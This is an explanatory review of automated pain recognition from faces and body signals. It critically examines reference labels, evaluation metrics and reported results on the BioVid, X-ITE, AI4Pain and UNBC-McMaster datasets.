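# Can automated pain recognition be trusted with patients? Evidence from laboratory, clinic and nursing home

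## What a pain recognition system measures and how it is tested

Automated pain recognition uses computers to estimate whether a person is in pain, and how severe the pain is, from signals that a camera or a body sensor can pick up. It grew out of work in the 1990s on software that recognises facial movements. Clinicians mostly assess pain by asking the patient to give a number from 0 to 10 (the numerical rating scale) or mark a point on a line (the visual analogue scale). Automated recognition is in demand because infants cannot answer, and neither can many people with dementia, severe intellectual disability or a tube in the throat in intensive care. Dabbagh and Madadi (2026), two anaesthesiologists commenting on a study of surgical patients, add people who are still groggy from an anaesthetic, are delirious, or do not share a language with the staff.

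Cascella, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2025) surveyed 628 health workers, nearly all in Europe, for *Expert consensus on feasibility and application of automatic pain assessment*, and 65% said they would use an automatic pain assessment tool. Of the possible benefits, respondents agreed most strongly that it could prevent too much or too little pain medication in patients with limited ability to communicate.

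### Pain, nociception and expression

In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) changed its definition of pain for the first time since 1979. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies real or possible damage to the body's tissues or resembles what people feel when there is such damage. One of the definition's six notes is that a person's report of pain should be respected. Another is that speech is only one of several ways to express pain, so a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain.

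The older IASP definition of pain included the phrase "described in terms of such damage", meaning tissue damage. Critics objected that this made language a requirement and left out newborns and people with impaired speech or cognition. The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, whom the IASP consulted, also objected that the definition confused what it is to be in pain with how others can tell. Pain recognition software deals only with how others can tell. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* (2026) that the new wording ties pain to tissue damage and then accepts pain where an observer can find no such damage.

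When a hot plate touches a volunteer's forearm, the heat is the stimulus, and it may or may not damage tissue. Nerve endings respond and send signals to the spinal cord and brain; this processing of harmful stimuli is called nociception. The volunteer feels pain, then expresses it, perhaps with a frown, a gasp or a word. In the laboratory, stimulus, nociception, pain and expression usually occur together, so it is easy to treat any one of them as a substitute for the others.

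Outside the laboratory, nociception and pain do not always occur together. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* explains that nociception can raise blood pressure or make a limb withdraw without any sensation of pain, which is why a surgeon's cut can still trigger such responses in an anaesthetised patient. Pain can also occur with no demonstrable damage, as in fibromyalgia or chronic migraine, or continue after an injury has healed. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* gives examples of both.

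Expression also corresponds only loosely to feeling. Prkachin and Hammal (2021) report in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* that a significant proportion of people in pain studies show no behavioural sign of it, and that the muscle that produces a smile sometimes contracts during pain. People can also fake a pained expression. In one experiment with ice water, untrained viewers distinguished real from faked pain 49% of the time, which is about chance, while software was correct 88% of the time. Prkachin and Hammal warn against building lie detectors on such results because the differences are small and the conditions artificial.

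### The kinds of pain that researchers record

Researchers who need pain to occur at set times usually induce or provoke it. Induced pain comes from heat, electric shock, pressure or cold, mostly in healthy volunteers. Provoked pain comes from a patient's own condition when someone moves a sore joint or presses on tender tissue. Clinical pain is the wider term for pain from illness, injury, surgery or treatment. It may be acute, meaning sudden and short, or chronic, meaning lasting or recurring for more than three months. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) explains that chronic pain involves different neural mechanisms from acute pain and that the current International Classification of Diseases treats it as a disease in its own right.

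Most of the available data are on induced pain. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (Fang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) lists eight databases of adults, with a total of 467 healthy volunteers and 47 patients. A model trained on such data learns mostly from healthy people reacting to pain that an experimenter started and could stop.

### From sensor to score

A pain recognition system records the face with a camera or the body with electrodes. The electrodes usually measure heartbeat, muscle tension and electrodermal activity (EDA), the change in skin conductance caused by sweat. Software cuts the recording into short windows, which last 5.5 seconds in BioVid, a widely used database of heat pain. Many facial systems work on single video frames. For each window, the software computes features, numbers that summarise it, such as the distance between brow and eyelid or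 the size of a rise in skin conductance. A classifier turns the features into an output, which may be "pain" or "no pain", one of several levels, or a score. A neural network can do both jobs and find its own features in the raw images or signals. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to bring its outputs as close as possible to reference labels, the values treated as the truth.

One recent system shows how many choices go into those steps. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 50 patients in the recovery room of an Iranian hospital. A webcam films at 30 frames a second, and the software uses the first 150 frames, about five seconds, to record the patient's resting face. It then tracks points on the face and converts their movement into six action units (AUs), which are single muscle movements in the Facial Action Coding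 System (FACS). Each action unit has a fixed weight, such as 0.25 for a lowered brow and 0.15 for a wrinkled nose. A separate program estimates the patient's emotion, and the system multiplies the pain score by 1.3 for anger or by 0.7 for happiness before it displays a number from 0 to 10. So a patient who looks angry, for whatever reason, scores higher than a calm one with the same measured muscle movement.

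Fang and colleagues consider body signals more reliable than faces because people cannot control them at will. That helps against faking, but sweat glands and the heart also respond to fear and stress. Prkachin and Hammal describe measures such as skin conductance as sometimes too responsive and sometimes not responsive enough to distinguish levels of pain.

### Three kinds of reference label

Because a model learns to reproduce its labels, the choice of label decides what its output means.

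A stimulus label records what the experimenter did, for instance "no heat" or "heat level 4". It is easy to produce and its timing is exact, but it does not record how much pain the person feels. Two volunteers may feel the same temperature very differently, so most laboratory databases adjust the heat or current to each volunteer beforehand. Even then, the label stays the same if the tenth burst hurts less than the first. Stimulus labels also cannot be used for pain such as that of a broken hip, where no experimenter controls the stimulus.

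An observer label comes from someone who watches the person being assessed. FACS coding takes an observer about 100 hours to learn, and coding one minute of video takes roughly 100 minutes. Researchers use the codes to compute the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity (PSPI), a score from 0 to 16 for pain-related movement of the face. A simpler method is to ask people to watch a clip and rate how much pain they see. Both methods work for someone who cannot speak, but they miss pain that does not show on the face, and Prkachin and Hammal cite a substantial literature in which observers underestimate the pain that does.

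Self-report comes closest to the IASP definition of pain, since only the person in pain experiences it. But some people hide pain out of stoicism, and people interpret the same scale differently. Prkachin and Hammal describe participants who rated ice-water pain at the very top of a line, then chose a considerably lower level on a later questionnaire about the same pain. Researchers still argue over whether self-report counts as ground truth. Self-report also tends to give one number for a whole recording, while FACS coding gives one for every frame.

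### How to read the test results

Accuracy is the share of answers that a system gets right, and it can mislead badly on its own. If 90 of 100 windows contain no pain, a program that always answers "no pain" is 90% accurate but misses every case of pain. Real data can be even more lopsided. In the UNBC-McMaster archive of videos of people with shoulder pain, fewer than 10 of 48,398 frames have a PSPI above 13, according to the review *Application of AI in Multilevel Pain Assessment Using Facial Images* (Huo, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The fair comparison is therefore with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. BioVid has five equally common classes, so guessing gives 20%. Two facial systems in the same review reached 27% and 37% on that task, which is better than guessing but still far from useful at a bedside.

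Sensitivity is the share of cases that a system detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. In an Iranian recovery-room study, Tarkhan and colleagues report 78.5% overall accuracy on four levels of pain, with patients' own ratings as the label. But sensitivity was 85% for no pain and 44% for severe pain, so the system missed more than half of the cases that patients rated as severe.

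The 78.5% overall accuracy is hard to reconcile with the other figures. In a four-way choice, overall accuracy is the average of the four sensitivities, weighted by how often each level occurs, and sensitivity for mild and moderate pain was at most 72%. Accuracy could reach 78.5% only if at least half of all ratings were zero, but the average rating was 4.4 out of 10. The figure probably comes from scoring each level separately against the others, which counts every level correctly ruled out as a success.

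Test results also depend on whether the model has trained on the same people. Frames from one person's video resemble each other, so a model that has trained on some of them can do well on the others by recognising the face. In leave-one-subject-out testing, researchers prevent this by training on all participants but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each participant. Huo and colleagues list F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, for a 2012 system by Zakia Hammal and Jeffrey Cohn. The system scored 0.96 when the researchers split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, but 0.67 under leave-one-subject-out testing.

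External validation tests a finished model on people, places or conditions that played no part in its development. Only 3 of the 45 facial studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed did this. Performance can drop sharply in these tests. Tarkhan and colleagues cite a 2026 model, EDi Pain, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with the labels in the shoulder archive (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Among 931 emergency patients, the correlation was 0.22.

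### What has to hold before a clinician can trust the score

Four things must all be true for a pain score of 7 on a screen to help a nurse decide whether to give morphine.

Test results show how well a system recognises pain only if the label it is tested against tracks felt pain. Huo and colleagues pooled six facial studies and found sensitivity and specificity of 98%. All six used the PSPI, a score based on facial expression, as the label, and the reviewers acknowledge that nobody had clinically validated it as a measure of individual pain. The 98% therefore describes agreement with the PSPI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* (2026), a review in a different field, calls this kind of problem "circular validation". The UNBC-McMaster archive includes patients' own ratings alongside the facial codes, so researchers can check one against the other. The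 problem is more extreme for the nociception level (NOL) index, a monitor for patients under general anaesthesia, because unconscious patients cannot rate their pain.

The signal a pain recognition system measures has to track the pain label. BioVid provides the easiest conditions for testing this, because the strength and timing of the heat are known. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* (2026) reports that one facial model distinguished no pain from the strongest heat with 73.2% leave-one-subject-out accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Studies of chronic pain, including one of people with cancer in the United States, test the same link when no experimenter controls when the pain begins.

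The relation has to hold in new patients and new settings. Direct evidence on this comes from PainMonit, a project that used the same sensors on laboratory volunteers and physiotherapy patients, and from studies of pain after surgery.

Finally, using the score has to improve care. Cascella and colleagues asked 26 pain specialists whether they agreed with ten statements, and counted 75% agreement as consensus. The statement on external validation reached 92.3%. After two rounds, only 73.1% agreed that automatic assessment can contribute to better treatment, and the same share agreed that it works for both acute and chronic pain. Evidence on patient benefit has to come from products that staff already use, such as the NOL index in operating theatres and PainChek, a phone app for nursing home residents with dementia.

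Pain recognition systems are hardest to test on the people who need them most, because those people cannot report their own pain to confirm the label, so researchers often test on others. Tarkhan and colleagues present their system as a help for patients who cannot communicate, but they enrolled only fully alert patients and excluded 10 of the 68 they screened because they were less alert. Only one of the 45 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed included people with dementia.

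## Heat pain in healthy volunteers: the BioVid database

The BioVid Heat Pain Database is the main benchmark for software that recognises heat pain. Because the researchers control the heat, the database is close to a best case, so a signal that cannot track the pain label here is unlikely to do so at a bedside.

### Recruitment, calibration and recording

Steffen Walter and colleagues introduced BioVid in 2013. As the review *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain* describes, they recruited 90 healthy adults, 30 in each of three age groups (18–35, 36–50 and 51–65), with equal numbers of men and women in each. Other researchers can obtain data from 87 of them. According to *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems*, the public documentation gives no reason for leaving out the other three.

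The experimenters first calibrated the heat for each volunteer. They placed a thermode, a block that heats the skin, on the right arm to find two temperatures. One was the pain threshold, which *ospEDA* (2026), a paper on analysing skin conductance, describes as the "first sensation of stinging". The other was the pain tolerance, the most heat the volunteer could bear. They then added two temperatures, one third and two thirds of the way from threshold to tolerance, so each volunteer had their own four heat levels.

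*Exploration of physiological sensors, features, and machine learning models for pain intensity* (Pouromran, Radhakrishnan and Kamarthi, 2021) describes the 25-minute main phase. The thermode delivered 80 short bursts of heat, 20 at each level, in random order. Between bursts it returned to a painless 32°C for 8 to 12 seconds. Meanwhile, a camera filmed the face and electrodes recorded electrodermal activity, heartbeat and the tension of the trapezius, a muscle of the neck and shoulder.

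The researchers then cut the recordings into 5.5-second clips, with 20 per person for each heat level and 20 for "no pain". The no-pain clips come from the last 5.5 seconds of the rest after a level 1 burst, when the body has the least to recover from. Part A, which most studies use, has 8,700 clips, made up of five classes of 20 clips for each of 87 people. Part B covers 86 people and adds the tension of two facial muscles, one at the brow and one at the cheek.

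### What level 4 measures

Two invented volunteers show what the labels mean. Anna first feels stinging at 42°C and reaches her limit at 48°C, so her four levels are 42, 44, 46 and 48°C. Ben first feels stinging at 45°C and reaches his limit at 49.5°C, so his levels are 45, 46.5, 48 and 49.5°C. A burst of 48°C is therefore labelled 4 for Anna and 3 for Ben.

Calibration adjusts the heat to each volunteer's sensitivity, but level 4 is only the top of a range that the volunteer set. Suppose Anna stopped the calibration when the heat became unpleasant, at a pain she would have rated 5 out of 10, while Ben continued until 9. Their hottest bursts are both labelled 4, so a model that predicts 4 for both is scored as correct each time.

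*Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* (Othman, Werner and colleagues, 2021) describes something like this in X-ITE, a later database from Ulm University that also adjusts the stimuli to each person. Some volunteers tolerated so much heat that the experimenters had to cap the temperature to prevent burns. Others ended up with a low tolerance, deliberately or not, possibly because they did not want to feel severe pain.

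BioVid offers no way to correct for this, because its labels do not use volunteers' ratings. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling*, call such labels "standardized proxies for pain" and state that they do not directly indicate what a person feels. *ospEDA* also uses a second collection, the ChonLab Pain Database, whose design comes closer to what a person feels because the strongest stimulus was the one that the volunteer had rated 7 out of 10.

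The steps between the levels are equal in degrees but may not be equal in pain. For Anna, the step from 42 to 44°C might add a little stinging, while the step from 46 to 48°C might double the pain. A model that confuses levels 1 and 2 may therefore be marked wrong even though the two levels felt much the same to the volunteer.

In *OpenAHBU*, a free toolkit for analysing faces, Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) define facial pain estimation as predicting the pain that observers perceive, but in BioVid no observers judged the participants' pain.

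### Scores from body signals

Most BioVid studies report results on one task, telling the no-pain clips from the level 4 clips, where guessing gives 50%. Models that use body signals do well on this task. *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* (Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores that different groups have obtained under leave-one-subject-out testing. The highest is 87.52%, which Farmani and colleagues reached in 2025 by combining electrodermal activity with heartbeat. Hihn and colleagues' own model uses the same two signals and reached 85.75%. A 2023 model by Lu and colleagues had already reached 85.56% with electrodermal activity alone, so more elaborate models have added about two points in two years.

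Accuracy falls quickly as the heat gets milder. The table gives Hihn and colleagues' results on BioVid, first for a model with no data from the person it is tested on, then for one with a few labelled clips from that person.

| Task | Guessing | No clips from the person | Some labelled clips from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or level 1 | 50% | 61.26% | 62.25% |
| No pain or level 2 | 50% | 67.07% | 68.06% |
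| No pain or level 3 | 50% | 76.15% | 77.01% |
| No pain or level 4 | 50% | 85.75% | 86.25% |
| All five classes | 20% | 35.49% | 40.06% |

Level 1 is painful by definition, since it is the temperature at which the volunteer begins to feel pain. The model separates it from rest only 61% of the time, and the best earlier model in Hihn and colleagues' comparison reached 63%. So the 86% figure describes how well body signals reveal heat at the limit of what someone will bear. Hospital staff would also need to notice pain well below that limit and to tell moderate pain from severe pain. The closest test of this in BioVid is the five-class task, where the score was 35%.

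The 85.75% score is also an average, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points across volunteers, so the model must have done far worse on some of them than on others. Hihn and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by personalising the model. It stores a typical example of each class and assigns a new clip to the class whose example it most resembles. In the personalised version, the examples come from the volunteer's own labelled clips.

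With ten clips per class, almost everyone's results improved. The gain was largest at levels 1 to 3, while the model became worse at recognising no pain. Hihn and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions were tested slightly differently, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A larger obstacle to using this method in care is that someone must supply the labelled clips. For a patient with advanced dementia, nobody can say for certain which moments were painful or how painful they were.

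Pouromran and colleagues had their models predict pain as a number from 0 to 4 rather than choose a class. Electrodermal activity was the most useful signal, and a model using only three features from it had an average error of 0.93 levels on people it had not seen, which they stress is less than one level. However, always answering 2 would give an average error of 1.2 levels, because the five classes are equally common. The model's error is a little under a quarter lower than that.

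There are two other reasons to expect lower scores outside the laboratory. First, Pouromran and colleagues rescaled each volunteer's features using that volunteer's whole recording, which contained a fixed mixture of rest and pain. A nurse has no such recording for a newly admitted patient. Second, the models use time windows set from the known onset of the heat. Hihn and colleagues start theirs four seconds after onset, which suits the delayed response of skin conductance, but pain on a ward has no marked onset.

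The no-pain clips are also an easy comparison because they show people resting, not people who are frightened, startled, feverish or out of breath. Testing on BioVid therefore cannot show that a model separates pain from other kinds of arousal.

### Scores from faces

Facial systems do clearly worse on the same task. *Faces of Experimental Pain* (Prajod, Schiller and colleagues, 2024) reports 70% accuracy for a neural network that tells no pain from the strongest heat in single images of the face. That is about 17.5 points below the best score from body signals, though the body-signal models judge whole clips. The gap is similar on SenseEmotion, another heat pain database, where Hihn and colleagues list scores of about 82% to 83% for body signals and 67% to 68% for a system that used only video.

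Researchers often make the facial task easier by leaving out difficult footage. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) is typical. It uses only the no-pain and level 4 clips, because earlier work had found little facial activity at the lower pain levels. It also omits the first two seconds of each level 4 clip, since most faces have not yet reacted by then. These choices are reasonable for developing a method, but a system used in a nursing home would also have to handle mild pain and the seconds before a grimace.

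Newer models do not always score higher. *Decentralized Tele-Rehabilitation via Edge AI-Oracle Architecture for Spatiotemporal Pain Assessment* (Bilous, Ostapchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system small enough to run on a patient's phone, so that no video has to leave it. The system measures distances between points on the face. On BioVid, its F1 score was 0.519 for people it had not seen, while tossing a coin gives about 0.5. The same model scored 0.683 on SynPAIN, the other dataset used, so a small model's results on one dataset may not show how well it will work on a phone with different patients.

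### Volunteers whose faces do not move

Othman and colleagues examined why faces are so hard to read in these experiments. They used X-ITE, in which volunteers received both heat and electric shocks, each at three strengths. Their data were 26,454 seven-second clips from 127 healthy adults aged 18 to 50. The task was to sort each clip into one of seven classes (no pain, three levels of heat and three of shock), where random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

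Many clips show a volunteer in pain with no visible facial reaction. Some people showed no reaction to weak stimuli, and some showed none even to the strongest. Othman and colleagues attribute this partly to ethical limits, since the pain that researchers may inflict is often too mild to show on the face. They report the same problem in BioVid.

Such clips are confusing to train on because they are labelled "severe heat" but look exactly like rest. Othman and colleagues reduced their influence by training a model and duplicating the training clips it scored above 0.3, on the assumption that clips a model can learn show a visible reaction. This enlarged the training set to 34,112 clips, so only about 29% of the originals passed this low threshold. The researchers left the test clips unchanged, including those without a visible reaction.

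The method had a tiny effect on accuracy, which rose from 27.1% to 27.8% for the best model and fell from 22.8% to 20.4% for another. Othman and colleagues present the method as an improvement, but changes of this size in both directions look more like noise. The method also could not have solved the underlying problem, because a model that has learned to give less weight to faces that do not move is no better at recognising pain in a person whose face does not move. It will still classify that person as having no pain.

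They also had two observers with some training in recognising facial pain sort about a tenth of the clips into the same seven classes. The observers were right 21.1% of the time, against 27.8% for the best model on the same clips.

The comparison put the observers at a disadvantage. They had to guess whether each reaction came from heat or electricity, using a rule that assigned slightly stronger reactions to electricity at every level, while the models could learn any real difference from thousands of labelled clips. Othman and colleagues point out that neither observer was a nurse or carer. The observers' answers were also marked against the machine's setting, which a good judge of pain may well get wrong. Othman and colleagues concluded that the technology was ready for clinical trials against established pain assessment. Such a trial would be useful, but there is little reason to expect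 success from a system that is wrong on more than 70% of laboratory clips.

### From heat to electric shocks

A model that has learned to recognise pain should still work when the cause of the pain changes. Moving from one kind of laboratory pain to another is easier than moving from volunteers to patients, because the people are still healthy and the pain is still applied at planned times.

Prajod and colleagues tested whether what a neural network learns from heat pain transfers to electrical pain. They took the network trained to separate no-pain from level 4 faces in BioVid and removed its last layer, so that it output 1,024 numbers for each face. They used these numbers to train two small classifiers on AI4Pain, a competition dataset of 65 volunteers who received electric shocks to the forearm and hand. AI4Pain has three classes: no pain, low pain (set at the volunteer's own threshold)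 and high pain (set at the volunteer's own tolerance). The competition assigned 41 volunteers to training, 12 to validation (used to adjust the models) and 12 to the final test.

The two classifiers reached 59% and 60% on the validation group, but 49% and 43% on the test group. The organisers' baseline models scored 40% from video and 43% from a headband that uses infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Prajod and colleagues conclude that features learned from heat can help recognise electric pain.

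The uneven number of clips in each class makes that conclusion doubtful. Each volunteer received 12 low and 12 high shocks but had only one resting period at the start, and Prajod and colleagues tested only its first ten seconds. Twelve test volunteers would supply 144 low-pain clips, 144 high-pain clips and 12 no-pain clips. A program that labelled every clip "low pain" would be right 48% of the time, so a score of 49% is about what a program could get without using the face.

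The validation results fit this count. The better of the two classifiers on the final test recognised 2 of the 12 no-pain clips in the validation group (17%), and only 10% of its "no pain" answers were right. In practice the test measures whether a model can tell weak shocks from strong ones, and barely measures whether it can tell pain from no pain.

Later work has raised the AI4Pain score only slightly. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares results on the 12 test volunteers. A 2024 model that used video reached 55.00%, and a 2025 model that combined video with the brain signal reached 55.69%. The paper's own model, which cuts the face into four quarters and analyses them together, reached 56.00%, the highest score in its comparison.

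These differences are too small to mean much. If there are 300 test clips, the step from 55.69% to 56.00% is one clip. Gkikas and colleagues also found that the bottom-left quarter of the face by itself gave 55.67%, one clip fewer than the whole face split into quarters. Even if all 300 clips were independent, chance would typically move a score by about three points, and clips from the same person are not independent. Gkikas and colleagues acknowledge the small test group and did not test the differences for statistical significance. They also could not compare groups of volunteers, because the dataset comes without official demographic information.

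An earlier study that Prajod and colleagues cite gives better support for transfer. In 2019 Othman and colleagues trained facial models on BioVid's heat and X-ITE's electric shocks and tested each on the other database. The models did about as well on the other database as on their own. Heat and electric shocks therefore probably produce similar expressions of pain, when the pain shows on the face at all.

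### From seconds to a minute

Duration matters more than the source of the pain. In *Pseudo-labeling based adaptations of pain domain classifiers*, Ricken, Gruss and colleagues (2025) used the body signals in X-ITE, which contains brief stimuli of four to five seconds and long stimuli of one minute. Each volunteer received every brief stimulus 30 times and every long one once, followed by five minutes of rest. The task was to distinguish no pain from the strongest stimulus.

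Ricken and colleagues cut each one-minute recording into 14 pieces as long as the brief clips. They used a model trained only on brief pain to classify each piece, then combined the classifications by vote to classify the whole recording. For comparison, they trained another model directly on the long recordings. They also tried to adapt the brief-pain model by pseudo-labelling, in which they used the model to label the long recordings, added those it labelled with high confidence to its training data and trained it again. The table shows the accuracy with all body signals combined, where guessing gives about 50%.

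| Model, tested on one-minute pain | Heat | Electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one-minute pain | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Trained on brief pain only | 66.4% | 72.8% |
| Trained on brief pain, then adapted | 70.0% | 80.4% |

Moving from pain lasting seconds to pain lasting a minute lowered accuracy by 13 points for heat and 16 for electric shocks, although the people, laboratory, electrodes and stimulators were the same. The drop was largest for models that used heartbeat. For electric pain, a heartbeat model trained on long recordings was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for one trained on brief pain.

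Differences in rescaling may have made the transfer harder, as Ricken and colleagues acknowledge, and this could explain part of the loss. They rescaled each long test recording using only the values within it. This removes any difference in overall level, so a minute of steadily raised sweating can look like a minute of steadily low sweating. For the models trained on long recordings, they rescaled each person's painful and painless recordings together, which kept that difference. A hospital could face the same difficulty if it has no painless recording of the patient for comparison.

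The recovery through adaptation is also less certain than it appears in the table. The adapted scores are the best of 24 combinations of settings, which Ricken and colleagues chose using the same accuracy they reported. There were about 245 long recordings for each type of pain, so the gain for heat is about nine recordings. When they replaced the model's guesses with the true labels, accuracy was lower, at 67.2% for heat and 76.4% for electric shocks. They suggest that the imperfect labels helped the model to generalise, but choosing the best of many settings would produce the same pattern.

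One reason for the drop is habituation, the weakening of a response when a stimulus continues or repeats. Ricken and colleagues cite earlier work in which people habituated to heat pain over time, women more than men. In their own earlier studies, models trained on brief pain did worse on the end of a one-minute stimulus than on its beginning. Skin conductance shows how this could happen. It rises and falls again after a burst of heat, and a model trained on bursts learns to detect that rise. When the heat stays on, skin conductance rises once, near the start, and most of the later segments contain no such rise.

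With habituation, the volunteer may feel less pain as the minute goes on, in which case the label "strongest heat" becomes wrong and the model's answer of "no pain" is closer to the truth. Or the pain may continue while the sweat glands stop responding to it, in which case the label is right and the model misses real pain. The label records only that the thermode was still hot, so only ratings from the volunteer during the stimulus could distinguish the two cases. The same ambiguity applies to BioVid's 80 bursts.

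A patient who has had an operation may hurt for hours or days, with no sharp beginning that a model could use and perhaps no painless period nearby for comparison. During that time the patient also sleeps, moves, eats, worries and receives drugs, and several of these directly change the heartbeat and skin conductance. Researchers cannot ethically reproduce this in volunteers. Ricken and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Bellmann and colleagues imitated long pain by joining short BioVid clips in random order. The resulting recording is longer, but each clip still contains a new response to a new burst of heat.

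Ricken and colleagues propose pseudo-labelling to prepare models for clinical use. A hospital would record its own patients without collecting pain ratings, and the model would label the recordings, retrain on them and gradually adapt. This is attractive where patients cannot rate their pain, but if the model starts by classifying steady pain as rest, it can add those mistakes to its training data and become more confident in them. Checking for this would require patients who can rate their pain. *Pseudo-labeling based adaptations of pain domain classifiers* describes the move from brief to long pain as still at the beginning.

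## Shoulder patients moving a sore arm: the UNBC-McMaster archive

Unlike BioVid, which recorded healthy volunteers and used temperatures as labels, the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive shows people who already had a sore shoulder. Most researchers who use the archive take a score for facial movement as their label. By 2019 the archive accounted for about 41% of published work on recognising pain from faces, according to a review that Prkachin and Hammal cite.

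### Four movements with each arm

Researchers at two Canadian universities recruited 129 people through physiotherapy clinics and notices on campus. *Painful Data*, by Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, lists complaints from arthritis and bursitis to dislocation, and over half of the people took medication for their pain. Each person lifted the sore arm sideways and forwards, turned it inwards and outwards, and did the same with the other arm. They first did this standing, moving each arm as far as they could. Then they lay on a bed while a physiotherapist moved the arm until it would go no further or they told her to stop.

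After each movement, patients used a visual analogue scale to mark the worst pain it had caused. They also picked words from two lists, one for how strong the pain was and one for how hard it was to bear. Trained observers later watched the videos and rated the pain they saw from 0 to 5.

The archive records provoked pain in real patients, which is closer to clinical pain than heat on a volunteer's arm. The pain is also very brief, with each movement lasting 5 to 15 seconds according to Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues (2021) in *Faces of clinical pain*. About 80% of the patients had been injured more than six months earlier, long enough to meet a common criterion for chronic pain, but Kunz and colleagues still describe the pain as acute because the movement triggered it. El Othmani and Naouali (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant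 learning*, less carefully describe the archive as "adult chronic pain". A model trained on it learns what a face does when an arm reaches a painful angle, which may have little in common with the face of someone whose shoulder has ached all night.

The public release is much smaller than the full study, with 200 clips (48,398 frames) of 25 people. Every clip comes from the tests in which patients moved their own arm. Kunz and colleagues used the physiotherapist's tests for their own work because those produced more facial expression than these did. *Head movements and postures as pain behavior* reports that patients rated the pain of the movements at 4.8 out of 10 on average for the sore arm and 1.4 for the other, which also hurt in several cases.

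### From six facial movements to one number

Certified coders graded 11 action units in each frame of the clips. They rated the strength of each unit from A to E, which converts to a score of 1 to 5, and an absent unit scores 0. Eye closure scores only 0 or 1. On 1,738 frames that two coders graded independently, they agreed 95% of the time.

The PSPI uses six of the action units:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

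AU4 lowers the brow, as in a frown. AU6 raises the cheeks and AU7 tightens the eyelids. Both narrow the eyes, so the formula counts only the stronger. AU9 wrinkles the nose and AU10 raises the upper lip, and again only the stronger counts. AU43 closes the eyes. The highest possible score is 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16.

Suppose a coder grades one frame as AU4 = 2, AU6 = 3, AU7 = 1, AU9 = 0, AU10 = 1 and AU43 = 1. The eyelid tightening (AU7) is not counted because the cheek raising (AU6) is stronger, so the score is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7. Only 383 frames in the archive, fewer than one in a hundred, score 7 or more.

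The formula does not take into account what the patient felt. A model trained on the PSPI learns to reproduce a FACS coder's scores, and if it did so perfectly, it would give this frame a 7 whether the patient was in agony, squinting at a bright lamp or exaggerating. Xu (2021) points out in *Automated Pain Detection in Facial Videos using Transfer Learning* that a sleeping person can score above zero because their eyes are closed. Lucey and colleagues, like many groups since, counted any score of 1 or more as pain, so closed eyes alone would count as pain.

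### How closely the score follows the patients' ratings

In three of the four examples that Lucey and colleagues print, the face peaked at a PSPI of 6, and the patients rated their pain 9, 6 and 6. In the fourth, the face peaked at 14 (the codes in the caption add up to 15), and the patient rated the pain 7. So the patient with by far the strongest expression reported less pain than one whose face peaked at 6.

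Using all 200 clips, Xu trained a neural network to predict patients' ratings from summaries of each clip's PSPI facial scores, such as the average and the maximum. For patients the network had not trained on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with their ratings, depending on the version. At 0.65, the facial scores account for about 42% of the variation in the ratings.

When Xu gave the network the separate action units as well, the correlation rose to 0.67 and the average error was 1.73 points on the 0 to 10 scale, compared with 2.44 for always guessing the average rating. Using facial coding done by people therefore removed less than a third of the error. A similar model that estimated the action units from the video did worse, with an error of 1.95 and a correlation of 0.55.

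The trained observers did about as well as the network with human coding. Xu reports an error of 1.76 for the observers and a correlation of 0.66 with the patients' ratings, though Lucey and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74. Averaging the network's estimate with the observer's reduced the error to 1.48, which modestly supports using such a system alongside a person.

Some of the remaining gap must come from the ratings, since people use the scale differently, but some pain also does not show. Observers saw no pain in 92 of the 200 clips, while patients rated their pain as zero in only 35, so in at least 57 clips a patient reported pain that a trained observer did not see. Many of these patients probably felt very little, because 42 of the 200 clips have a rating of 1. Even if observers saw no pain in any of those 42, at least 15 clips remain in which the patient gave a rating of 2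 or more and the observer saw none.

### Four frames in five score zero

Of the 48,398 frames, 40,029 have a PSPI of 0, so a program that always answers "no pain" is 82.7% accurate. Huo and colleagues list a 2015 system with 87.4% accuracy, less than five points better, and two systems that sorted frames into four levels and reached 75%, which is worse. Some groups discard part of the no-pain frames before testing, so readers need to check each paper closely to know what to compare its accuracy with.

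Average error has the same weakness. By Lucey and colleagues' frame counts, a program that answers 0 for every frame would have an average error of 0.37 to 0.55 PSPI points. El Othmani and Naouali report an average error of 0.89 for their system and 0.68 for the best earlier one in their comparison. If these figures are PSPI points averaged over all frames, both systems have a larger error than the program that always answers 0.

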